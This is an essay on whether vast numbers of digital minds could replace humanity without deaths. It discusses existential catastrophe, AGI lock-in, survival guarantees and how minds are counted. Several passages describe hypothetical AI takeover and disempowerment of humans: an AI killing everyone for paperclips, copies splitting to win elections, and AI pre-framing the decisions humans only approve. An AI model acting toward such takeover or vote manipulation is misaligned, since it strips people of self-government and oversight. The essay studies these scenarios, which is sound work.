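# When Outnumbering or Marginalizing Humans Counts as Replacing Them

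## Extinction, survival guarantees and minds that are not human

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive, and preventing it is what people usually mean by protecting humanity's long-term survival. But a population can also lose its place in the world while its members go on living. Philosophers and AI researchers take that possibility seriously, mostly because machines may one day have minds of their own.

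Suppose ten billion healthy humans someday share the world with a quadrillion minds that run on computers. Humans are one mind in every hundred thousand. They own almost nothing and decide nothing beyond their own households. Nobody killed anyone to bring this about. The machine population grew enormously and the human population didn't. The human species has plainly survived, with more members than it has today, but it is hard to say that human self-government has, or a civilization that humans steer. So anyone who promises that humanity will survive has to say which of these they mean to preserve.

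"Human" here means a member of *Homo sapiens*. Whether genetically enhanced descendants or people who have copied their minds into software would also count is an open question.

### What extinction leaves out

People who study the worst possible outcomes concluded some time ago that these include more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists several disasters that would leave survivors but be about as bad as extinction: a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, a permanent global totalitarian regime, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

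The usual name for this wider class is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines it more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and sorts such catastrophes by what they leave behind: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but stuck in a form with little or no value.

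Greaves concludes that humanity's potential is best understood as expected value, the average worth of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Her counterexample to defining it as the best future still possible is a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever falling. The best future is still possible under that dictatorship, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential, yet the takeover looks like a catastrophe if anything does. The same reasoning applies to the ten billion, since a slim chance of regaining their position would not make up for losing it.

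The concept protects *Homo sapiens* less than it seems to, because the potential in question need not belong to our species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his focus on humanity does not exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, and a further passage in which he extends the word "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Greaves says more bluntly that if another kind of being, including AI, took over from humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings were also intelligent and sentient. She even allows for a case in which AI without any feelings takes the place of an extinct humanity and then creates large numbers of other beings who live well.

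So if the quadrillion machine minds are flourishing, an impartial observer could find no existential catastrophe in the opening case. Analysts widened the term to include losses short of death, but it can still exclude what someone who cares about humans in particular would count as a loss here.

Disempowerment comes closer to describing what has happened to the ten billion. It means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can happen to people who are safe. It might come suddenly, through a takeover by AI systems, or gradually, as firms and governments stop depending on people. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that an AI that disempowered humanity, or even killed it, would probably go on to build a growing civilization. Judging that outcome bad in the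 long run therefore requires believing that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human-led one, not just that some civilization is better than none.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, if such minds can exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses a stricter definition, "computer systems capable of subjective experience", which makes consciousness the test. The category could include copies of particular people. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* describes a simulation of a specific person that reacts to virtual events just as that person would. Karnofsky assumes for the essay that such a simulation would be conscious. If some of the quadrillion were such copies, the human share in the opening case would depend on the open question about descendants.

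Whether any current AI system is a mind is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allowed that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that silicon could support consciousness if it ran the right computations, but call it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle (1980), have argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, a view Bostrom and Shulman cite and reject.

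Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields. The median respondent put 90% on digital minds being possible in principle, 65% on someone creating them by 2100, and 20% on their emergence by 2030. These estimates may be too high because, as Caviola and Saad warn, people who already think digital minds likely or important may have been more willing to take part. The respondents also expected society to disagree substantially about whether such minds exist, even after they had arrived, so one person could count a quadrillion minds where another counts none.

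### Why anyone wants a permanent guarantee

A survival guarantee is a commitment, meant to be permanent, that humanity will continue. The simplest kind is an extinction-only guarantee, which its makers breach only if no humans remain. The ten billion could live under such a guarantee and have no grounds to claim a breach.

Part of the reason for making the protection permanent, rather than a promise that each generation renews, is that the risk of a lapse accumulates over time, and a single lapse is enough because extinction is irreversible. A protection with a 99.9% chance of lasting through any given year has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a one in twenty thousand chance of lasting ten thousand.

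Bostrom and Shulman add a reason based on speed. Humans have generally been able to hope to see only a few wars, revolutions or mass expropriations in a lifetime. If such events kept their historical frequency but ran on the faster timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to die of old age. They conclude that human security would require an "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable socioeconomic protections. This assumes that politics speeds up along with thought, which seems plausible where machines do the fighting and governing, but less so where events still depend on the pace of human decisions.

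This would matter little if permanence were out of reach, as history suggests it is. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The case that the future could be different comes mainly from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). Roughly, lock-in means that an arrangement of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. The paper defines a feature of the future as locked in when real uncertainty about how it will turn out gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. It avoids the word "impossible" because that requires specifying who could change things, which is hard when some of the agents are machines designed to dislike certain changes. Forethought has a similar worry, since in many of the scenarios that matter the powerful could change course but never do. The opening case might be like that, with digital minds that could hand power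 back but never choose to.

Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that with AGI, people could preserve very detailed values without losing any information, and could build institutions that pursue those values competently until something outside stops them. They argue that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They say much less about how likely this is than about whether it is feasible.

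AI makes this possible by taking over the work of keeping the institution alive. Every institution so far has depended on people, who die, change their minds, have ambitions of their own, and sometimes join coups. If loyal AI systems did everything the institution needed to survive, from commanding its army to producing its energy, no strike, succession crisis or mutiny could bring it down. Storing the institution's values perfectly would not by itself keep them in force.

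The remaining parts of the argument deal with ways in which the arrangement could still fail:

- **Loss of meaning.** Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology created, because writing records too little of what they thought. An AI that had absorbed a set of values in depth could answer questions about new cases. Its owners could keep many copies and correct each one against the majority, which makes the chance that random damage corrupts most of them fall exponentially with the number of copies. Reliable computation is affordable too: to keep the error rate constant over *w* operations takes on the order of *w* log *w*.
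- **Drift.** AI systems have to learn about the world, and learning might shift their values. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones, and start up the untouched original for hard decisions. A very cautious institution could ban whole lines of philosophical inquiry.
- **Disruption from outside.** Dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano starves people by blocking the sun, but AI systems could run on nuclear power. Human opponents would face far more loyal machines than there are humans, enough in principle to assign one to watch each person.

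Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a society could preserve information and defend itself against disruption, but less certain that its AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, which a civilization could achieve by stagnating completely. Leaving alien civilizations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. If that fails and people keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect humans to be permanently disempowered.

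The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would lock in values. His Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book in which the philosopher William MacAskill makes a related case, points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values change all the time, and that software is immortal but still rots. He adds that immortality need not lead to a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals. His examples seem to be a good objection to the idea that undying machines would automatically have fixed values. They are weaker against *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on resets, supervision and comparison with a stored original, none of which a firm can do with its founders. Hanson's doubts about takeover do apply to that paper, because the longest timescales require a dominant power. But the two sides are partly answering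 different questions, since Hanson doubts that any one power will come to dominate, while Finnveden and colleagues ask what such a power could do if most of the world agreed to create it.

In Forethought's version of the argument, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, puts military and police robots under its rules, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors still follow the constitution. That constitution could be a promise that humanity will continue. Enforcing it this way would also help prevent the strong from taking back their promise to the weak. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them.

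The guarantee has two problems. Any gap in it would last as long as the guarantee itself, unless its makers had left a way to amend it or had taught the enforcer the purpose behind the words. The guarantee is also durable because the institution can do without humans, and the ten billion lost their influence for much the same reason. Humans need not lose all influence, since an institution that nobody could overthrow might still let its population change the rules by voting, as the same authors note. But humans would have the vote because the institution's design allowed it, not because anyone needed their cooperation.

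### Number, economy and culture

The ten billion have lost ground in three respects, and a population could lose ground in any one of them alone.

Numerical dilution occurs when other minds multiply and the human share of all minds falls, without any humans dying. Software can be copied quickly, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could vastly outnumber humans in a relatively short time. Of the three losses, only this one depends on machines having minds.

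Economic marginalization is the loss of human importance to production, spending and investment decisions. People are economically marginalized if the economy would run much the same without human workers, customers and owners, whether or not those people have enough to live on.

Cultural marginalization is the loss of human influence over which ideas, works and norms spread. Humans might keep writing songs and arguing about morality but have little effect on what other people or machines sing or believe.

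Such a loss can be absolute, leaving humans with less than they had, or relative, leaving them with a smaller share but possibly more than they had. In number, the ten billion have suffered only a relative loss, because there are more of them than there are people now. Wealth is less clear. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a compromise in which digital minds receive the vast majority of resources and humans keep some, in a world that produces far more than it would without those minds. One per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times today's entire economy. The statement that the ten billion "own almost nothing" could therefore mean that they are destitute, or that they are rich but have a very small share.

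## What it means to replace a population without killing it

Knowing whether the ten billion are rich or destitute doesn't settle whether the digital minds have replaced them. The word "replace" is easiest to examine in a case where nobody disputes that it applies.

In 1920 American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million, and tractors outnumbered the animals for the first time, according to the farm news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba, reporting for the US Department of Agriculture in the late 1950s, described an "almost complete replacement" of horses and mules by mechanical power. Tractors had taken over most of the pulling, but millions of horses and mules were still alive when Csorba wrote, and farmers still used some of them for light work such as pulling planters.

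### A position, a new holder and a reason

When people say that B replaced A, they mean that A used to hold some position, B holds it now, and B's gain explains A's loss. They often leave the position unnamed. A rough test of the explanation is whether A would have kept the position if neither B nor any other newcomer had appeared. The test removes other newcomers as well as B because tractors replaced horses even if some other machine would soon have done so without them.

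A population can be replaced in one position but not in another. US horse numbers, for example, seem to have partly recovered. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, an undated enthusiasts' page, lists just over 3 million horses and mules in 1960 and about 10.3 million horses in a later estimate. The source is weak, and only the first figure includes mules. But even if the figures are roughly right, horses haven't regained their old role, because very few of them pull ploughs.

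Head counts are also a poor guide to who does the work. One tractor can do the work of several horses, so tractors did not outnumber the animals until the number of animals had fallen by more than four-fifths. Counting digital minds could mislead in the same way if each one does far more or far less work than a person.

For the ten billion, the possible positions come out like this:

| Position | Can both populations hold it at once? | Have the ten billion lost it to digital minds? |
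|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Yes | No |
| Being the majority of all minds | No | Yes |
| Doing the economy's work | Yes, by dividing it | The case as described leaves this open |
| Making the culture | Yes, though audiences have limited time | The case as described leaves this open |
| Making the decisions that affect everyone | Yes, by sharing power, but only one side can have the last word | Yes |

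Only one population can be the majority, so digital minds take that position from humans just by multiplying. But both populations can be alive at once, unless digital minds crowd humans out or kill them.

Being outnumbered can leave a people in very different positions. Real colonisation mostly came with killing, disease and seized land, so suppose instead that nine million newcomers move peacefully into a country of one million. The original people become a minority. If the newcomers become citizens, obey the existing laws and marry into local families, it may be hard after two generations to find separate populations to compare. If they come as settlers who set up their own courts and parliament, and the old ones lapse, the original people also lose control of political decisions, though the newcomers are just as numerous. Believers in the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, which alleges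 a plot to replace white populations through immigration, ignore this difference when they treat a change in numbers as the loss of a country.

### Extinction, succession, coexistence and decline

Replacement and human extinction can happen together, but neither requires the other. An asteroid could kill everyone and leave humanity's positions empty.

Positions can also become empty while some people are still alive. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In this case, humanity has declined without a successor. In coexistence, by contrast, two populations share a position, as humans and digital minds might share the work of an economy.

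Succession only means that B holds a position after A. If a founder retires because she is tired and leaves the firm to her deputy, he succeeds her. People would say that he "replaced" her, but she was leaving anyway, and he was promoted because she left. If she steps down because he is plainly better at the job, and she would otherwise have stayed, he has replaced her in the stricter sense, even if they part on good terms.

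Children take over every position in the table from their parents within a century, and nobody thinks this replaces humanity, because the parents would have aged and died anyway and because humans hold the positions throughout. People who welcome a future run by machines sometimes describe them as our children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did in the title of his book *Mind Children*. The first reason doesn't apply to digital minds. Individual humans age, but a population that keeps having children need not, so humans could have kept their positions without digital minds. The second reason applies only if digital minds count as human, which is the open question about descendants.

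A species can also end by changing. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a thought experiment in which *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. No members of *Homo sapiens* remain, but no second population ever lived alongside them and took anything from them. The species is therefore extinct and has a successor, but it was not replaced.

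Neanderthals are a harder case. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, modern humans now live where they did, and most people outside Africa carry one or two per cent Neanderthal DNA. Whether modern humans replaced them depends on why they disappeared, which researchers still dispute. If the climate had already wiped them out, modern humans moved into empty land and replaced no one. If modern humans took their game and shelter, or absorbed their small groups by having children with them, that was replacement, and absorption would have required no killing. The surviving DNA is weak evidence against replacement, because there is no longer a Neanderthal population that hunts and makes its own decisions.

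### The argument for replacement without deaths

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One population replaces another when it takes the other's place.
2. Humanity's place consists in some position X.
3. Digital minds could take X without any deaths.
4. So digital minds could replace humanity without any deaths.

"Without any deaths" has to mean without any deaths beyond those that would have happened anyway. A population can still shrink this way if fewer are born. The fall in American horse numbers took 34 years, longer than most horses live, so farmers could have caused it largely by breeding fewer horses, whether or not they did.

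The best objection to the opening premise is that taking someone's place isn't enough to count as replacing them, because the place may already have been empty. The tired founder's deputy took her place, and modern humans took the Neanderthals' place if they moved into land the Neanderthals had already left. Requiring B's gain to explain A's loss rules out these cases.

The claim that humanity has a place at all is much easier to challenge. Horses had a place on a farm because farmers gave them a job, but nobody gave humanity one, and perhaps all it can lose as a species is its existence. Ecologists say that one species can displace another from its niche, but a niche is roughly the conditions and resources a species needs to live, and the ten billion humans still have those. On this view, they have lost things they would have liked to keep, but digital minds haven't replaced humanity, because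 it keeps its place as long as it exists.

There is some historical support for the idea that humanity can have a place in the world without steering it. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all that time people were scarce, lived in small foraging bands and controlled nothing beyond them. If humanity's place depended on steering the world, humanity would have had no place for most of its existence.

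Finneron-Burns describes cases that seem to count against the objection. Besides the last surviving couple, they include a virus that removes people's ability to reason, and a world in which everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Humans exist in each case, but she thinks humanity has ended. She proposes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

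If she is right, existing isn't enough, but people can have reason, culture and flourishing regardless of what anyone else has. The ten billion could be clever, musical and happy, and so meet her definition in full, while a quadrillion digital minds ran everything around them. Even on this demanding account, humanity has no position that others could take while humans lived well.

She comes closer to naming one when she explains why she insists on human bodies. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, and she suggests that it matters to us that humans are the species doing these things. This could be a wish that humans keep making art and doing science, which the ten billion may well be doing, or a wish that no one else outdo them. The kinship she appeals to seems to support only the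 first wish. People who love their families want them to thrive, and few think this requires the neighbours to do worse.

A better reply to the objection is that people can value a position whether or not nature assigned it to humanity, and keeping that position can be part of what they want when they want humanity to continue. The most plausible candidate is collective self-government, in which humans decide their own common affairs. Humans don't have to be the strongest or the most numerous to govern themselves, just as Iceland doesn't have to outnumber its neighbours, and digital minds could govern themselves alongside humans. Foraging bands governed themselves on a small scale, so this reply is also consistent with the point about history. The ten billion have lost self-government because they decide nothing beyond their own households.

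It isn't always obvious who holds this position. KunYuan, who founded the Singapore company Trantor Labs, describes in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum a future in which people still click, sign and approve, but AI has already framed each problem, screened the evidence and ranked the options. KunYuan calls this end state "subjecthood death". The essay is a position piece that grew out of building AI agents, so it is weak evidence that this is happening. The ambiguity is real, though, because giving official approval and forming the judgement behind it are different positions, and humans could keep giving approval after AI has taken over the judgement.

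The premise that digital minds could take X peacefully requires only one possible peaceful route, and people could provide one by handing over tasks one at a time because machines did them better. The peace might not last. People might fight to keep their position, and whoever makes the decisions also controls what humans need to live, so a takeover that kills no one at first might kill a great many later. These are serious doubts about what would probably happen, and anyone writing a guarantee should worry about them, but they don't show that a peaceful takeover is impossible.

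A more basic problem is that the argument works only if "humanity's place" refers to the same position throughout. Almost everyone would include existing in humanity's place, but digital minds can't take that position while any humans are alive. Digital minds could most easily become the majority of all minds, but being the majority is much less plausible as humanity's place. Showing that humanity has a place because it exists, and that digital minds could outnumber humans, therefore doesn't show that digital minds could take humanity's place. Collective self-government seems to do best on both counts, because people have reason to regard it as humanity's and could lose it without dying.

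Someone who still denies that a species has a place others can take could accept a weaker conclusion, that digital minds could replace humans as the majority, as workers or as decision-makers without any deaths. This may be enough for people drafting a guarantee of human survival, since they can choose which positions to protect without settling what humanity essentially is.

### Must the loss be permanent, complete or unwanted?

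Replacement doesn't seem to have to be permanent. If oil had run out in 1960 and farmers had gone back to horses, tractors would still have replaced horses until then. Decision-making power is a special case, because being able to take it back is part of having it. Owners who let a manager run their shop still have the final say if they can fire her. So if humans could resume control by an ordinary vote, they would only have delegated their decisions. But if only a lucky revolt could restore human control, digital minds would have replaced humans as the ones who decide, even though the loss might not be permanent.

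The loss also does not have to be complete. Csorba wrote of replacement while millions of horses remained and some still worked. If the loss had to be complete, one horse still pulling a plough would mean that horses had not been replaced. Replacement seems to come in degrees, so its boundary is vague.

It is harder to settle whether a loss must be unwanted to count as replacement. Suppose humans hold a free and well-informed vote, and a large majority chooses to hand all collective decisions to digital minds permanently. One might say that nobody has replaced anyone, because humans got what they chose.

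But under the test this is still replacement, because without digital minds humans would have gone on governing themselves, just as the founder with the better deputy would have stayed in her job. Some people also voted against the handover, and their descendants will live under it without having voted. If being wanted ruled out replacement, the same handover would be replacement for those who opposed it but not for those who supported it. It makes more sense to say that digital minds replaced humans as the ones who decide, and that most humans agreed to it. Their agreement matters a great deal to whether anyone wronged them.

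### Torres's kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres sorts kinds of human extinction partly by what comes afterwards. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six and defines three of them:

- **Terminal extinction** occurs if our species dies out forever.
- **Final extinction** occurs if our species dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction** occurs if we have successors, but they "lack some attribute or capacity that one considers to be very important".

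The missing attribute in normative extinction could be consciousness, or a moral status like ours. Torres's example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible that kills everyone for the materials. That would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, and the AI would still be there. It would also be normative extinction for people who think a world that contains only paperclip-making has no value.

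Torres defines normative extinction without saying whether every human must die first. The paperclip example suggests that they must, as does the description of a successor as something that "comes after us." If that reading is right, the ten billion haven't undergone normative extinction, even if the digital minds have no inner lives.

Mantella's *La dictadura del futuro* (2026) gives a looser version, drawn from Torres's 2023 book on human extinction. It defines phyletic extinction as the end of a species and normative extinction as the end of one or more properties that we think matter, and either can happen without the other. Mantella's example of normative extinction alone is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but humanity, in his view, does not. By that account, the ten billion could go normatively extinct while all of them were alive, and a guarantee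 against phyletic extinction alone would not cover this.

What people mean by "extinction" also depends on what they mean by "human". Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists, like Ord, count our successors as part of humanity, so two people who both promise to prevent human extinction could want opposite things. Mantella suspects that most people in the West would care very little about leaving the species behind if they could still feel, think, speak and judge.

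In the 2023 article, Torres accuses a cluster of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, of caring only about final and normative extinction. The article's quotations from Ord and Bostrom show that both would welcome some kinds of successor and think that keeping humans as they are forever would be a serious loss. The quotations are weaker evidence that either writer is indifferent to what happens to *Homo sapiens* along the way. The distinction between the definitions is valid whether or not the accusation is fair.

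None of the three kinds covers a peaceful takeover by a quadrillion digital minds that are conscious, wise and kind. Such minds wouldn't be deficient successors, and the ten billion humans living beside them wouldn't be extinct, but those humans would still have lost their self-government.

### Whether replacement is bad

Whether Torres's normative extinction has happened depends on what one considers important. By contrast, once people have agreed on a named position, they can agree that B has replaced A in it and still disagree about whether this was good.

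Most people are probably glad that tractors replaced horses, which took a great deal of land to feed. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor's effect on American agriculture, the cropland that fed American horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and from 1880 to 1920 the animals on farms consumed the output of roughly 22% of all harvested cropland. It is less clear whether the change was good for horses, since far fewer lived afterwards but fewer had to pull ploughs.

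Some reasons to object to human extinction don't apply to replacement. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a recent argument that preventing extinction matters partly because of values that attach to humanity's existence, beyond the welfare of future people. If the value lies simply in humanity's existing, it is still there while the ten billion are alive, and this argument gives them no reason to object to being replaced.

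Other reasons depend on people's attachments. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, but that people can reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. Handfield, in *A good exit*, similarly finds that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour earlier extinction.

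Lenman and Handfield write about the end of the species, but it seems natural to extend their arguments to a loss of position, because many human projects need more than living humans. A parliament needs decisions to make, and a novelist who hopes later generations will care about her books needs readers who do. Digital minds might be such readers, and Lenman's reason would then give her little cause to mind being outnumbered. But digital minds couldn't carry on the project of someone devoted to the parliament, which was for humans to govern themselves.

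## Humans as a tiny fraction of all minds

How soon digital minds could outnumber humans depends on how they reproduce, how much they cost to maintain, and why anyone would want so many of them.

### How digital minds could multiply

Human populations grow slowly because pregnancy takes nine months and children take most of two decades to grow up. Digital minds would skip both stages. Computers copy software exactly and very quickly, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, so a copy of a digital mind could start work at once, knowing everything the original knew.

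The main limit would then be hardware. Companies would have a reason to build more as long as the minds running on it earned enough to cover its cost. Computing has become much cheaper over the decades, and if that continues, a mind that can't pay for its hardware one year may be able to a few years later.

Digital minds would probably be cheap to keep as well. They wouldn't need food or medicine, and virtual goods could meet many of their other wants. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, so each would use 1/120 as much energy as a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the trend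 in hardware prices. That seems fair, because nobody knows how much computation a mind like ours needs. But even if digital minds cost as much to keep as people do, their population could still grow quickly, provided that each one earned more than it cost.

Growth would slow when something else, such as energy or raw materials, ran short. By then, Shulman and Bostrom suggest, competition could have pushed wages down to about what it costs to run a digital mind, which might be too little for a human to live on.

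To see how the human share would change, suppose there are 8.2 billion humans, roughly today's number, and one million digital minds. The number of digital minds doubles every year and the number of humans stays the same. Leaving animals aside, the shares come out like this:

| Years | Digital minds | Human share of all minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 89% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 50% |
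| 20 | 1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1 quadrillion | 0.0008% |

Humans make up almost nine in ten of all minds after ten years and half after thirteen. The number of humans makes little difference. Twice as many humans would delay parity by one year, and falling human birth rates would bring it forward by about the same amount. Starting with a thousand digital minds instead of a million would delay every date by ten years. The doubling time matters most, since a population that doubled every six months would reach the end of the table in fifteen years.

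### What counts as one mind

The table depends on being able to tell where one digital mind ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, and they ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. The copies start out identical, but each then has its own task and memory.

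Arbel and colleagues ask whom the law should hold responsible when an AI does damage, and they propose treating AIs that share goals as one agent. In their example, nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, and the law has to treat them as one.

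This rule makes sense for deterrence, but it is an odd way to count minds. Twins who cared about each other that much would still be two people, each able to feel pain separately. Arbel and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they set questions of consciousness aside.

Writers who care about experience tend to count minds differently. *When Should We Protect AI* (2026), a framework for protecting AI systems that might be conscious, treats each running instance as a separate subject but allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that a mind running twice as fast has twice as much subjective time. In their earlier paper, they left open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running a second time. *Where is the Mind* (2026) raises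 the possibility that a single language model hosts several minds, perhaps of different kinds, which would also increase the count.

The choice of rule can change the human share from almost everything to almost nothing. Suppose a company has made a trillion copies of one digital mind. At any moment it runs ten billion of them, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, and pauses the rest. All of them want the same things. The world's 8.2 billion humans then have these shares:

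| What counts | Digital total | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy, running or paused | 1 trillion | 0.8% |
| Copies running now | 10 billion | 45% |
| Running copies, weighted by speed | Equivalent to 10 trillion | 0.08% |
| Groups with the same goals | 1 | Almost 100% |

It isn't obvious which rule is right. A person in a dreamless sleep still counts as a person, which is a reason to count paused copies too. But a sleeper will normally wake up, and a paused copy that nobody ever restarts seems more like a recipe than a person. Weighting minds by speed makes sense for measuring how much experience there is, but less sense for allocating votes, since few people think quick-witted citizens should get more of them.

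In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) explain why this matters for democracy. They draw on John Rawls's idea that a full member of society is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. They argue that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they expect that developers would have to build these capacities deliberately. Such artificial persons would have claims to political rights, but "one person, one vote" depends on persons being distinct and easy to count. Humans are usually easy to count because each has one body and remains the same person. An artificial person could split into many duplicates, merge them again, or restore itself from a saved copy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many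 persons such a system contains. Electoral law would need one, because otherwise a system could gain votes by splitting the day before an election and merging the day after.

They also think that personhood requires persistence. A language model instance that runs for a few minutes might be able to feel, but they find it much less clear that it could be a person. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure might lead owners to erase outdated minds often and run newer ones on the same hardware. A vast population of such short-lived minds might include few persons in this sense.

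### What forecasters expect

Caviola and Saad's respondents were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people who worked on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median respondent put 40% on someone creating a digital mind by 2040 and 50% by 2050. The median estimate that this would ever happen was 73%, and one reason it wasn't higher is that some respondents thought a catastrophe might come first.

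Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the collective welfare capacity of digital minds would grow after the first one was created. This capacity is how much all digital minds together could benefit or suffer in ways that matter morally. They didn't specify how to tell one mind from another, partly because they couldn't find a suitable rule. They told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match the capacity of a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

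The median respondent expected growth from a thousand to a trillion in nine years, which takes about thirty doublings, or more than three a year, compared with one a year in the example above. One reason was that companies which had just trained the first digital mind would already own enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Others expected weak demand, regulation or energy shortages to slow growth, and a few expected it to be very slow. Even without the respondents who answered "never", the mean time to match a trillion humans was nearly 500 years.

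One mind with an enormous capacity for welfare could add as much to the total as many ordinary ones, so these aren't forecasts of how many minds there would be. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first decade. Large numbers of minds would therefore probably have to account for much of the total. The assumption about 2040 is a bigger problem. One respondent pointed out that if digital minds arrive that early, they are presumably easy to make, so the assumption favours fast growth.

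In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts individual digital minds, which he defines by visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He leaves open whether they are conscious. He counts them from the user's side, so one model that plays a hundred people's virtual friends counts as a hundred minds. He projects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude and set aside the possibility that AGI changes everything.

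Shiller thinks demand will be the main limit on the number of digital minds, because there will probably be enough computing power for most of the uses people want. His median projection consists mostly of companions, assistants and game characters, and each person wants only a limited number of these. If everyone had five digital companions, humans would still be one in six of all minds. Their share could fall much further if people ran digital minds for purposes that don't depend on the number of humans, such as doing office work or populating simulations. Shiller thinks these uses are unlikely to dominate but could involve enormous numbers of minds if they did. So whether humans become a tiny fraction may depend more on whether most digital minds are companions than on how easily they can be copied.

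### How a small share could harm humans

Suppose a quadrillion digital minds live in a distant galaxy and never have contact with Earth. Humans would be a tiny fraction of all minds, but nobody's life would be worse as a result.

By a common rough estimate, Earth has about ten quintillion insects, more than a billion for each person. If insects have minds, humans are already a far smaller fraction of all minds than the ten billion people in the opening case, and hardly anyone sees this as a loss. Some people might still care about humanity's share for its own sake, as a French speaker might mind that English has more speakers. That preference is real, but it seems a weak reason to stop anyone else from existing.

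Being a small fraction of all minds harms humans only if greater numbers give other minds power or claims on resources. Digital minds, unlike insects, might vote and draw benefits.

**Majority voting.** Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds had equal votes and were an overwhelming majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property law. This wouldn't harm humans if digital minds disagreed with one another as much as people do, or wished humans well. The danger is greatest where someone can choose what new voters want, and it then arises long before humans are a minority. A party that lost an election by 49 million votes to 51 million could win the next one by commissioning slightly more than two million copies of a loyal digital mind, even though humans would still be 98% of the electorate.

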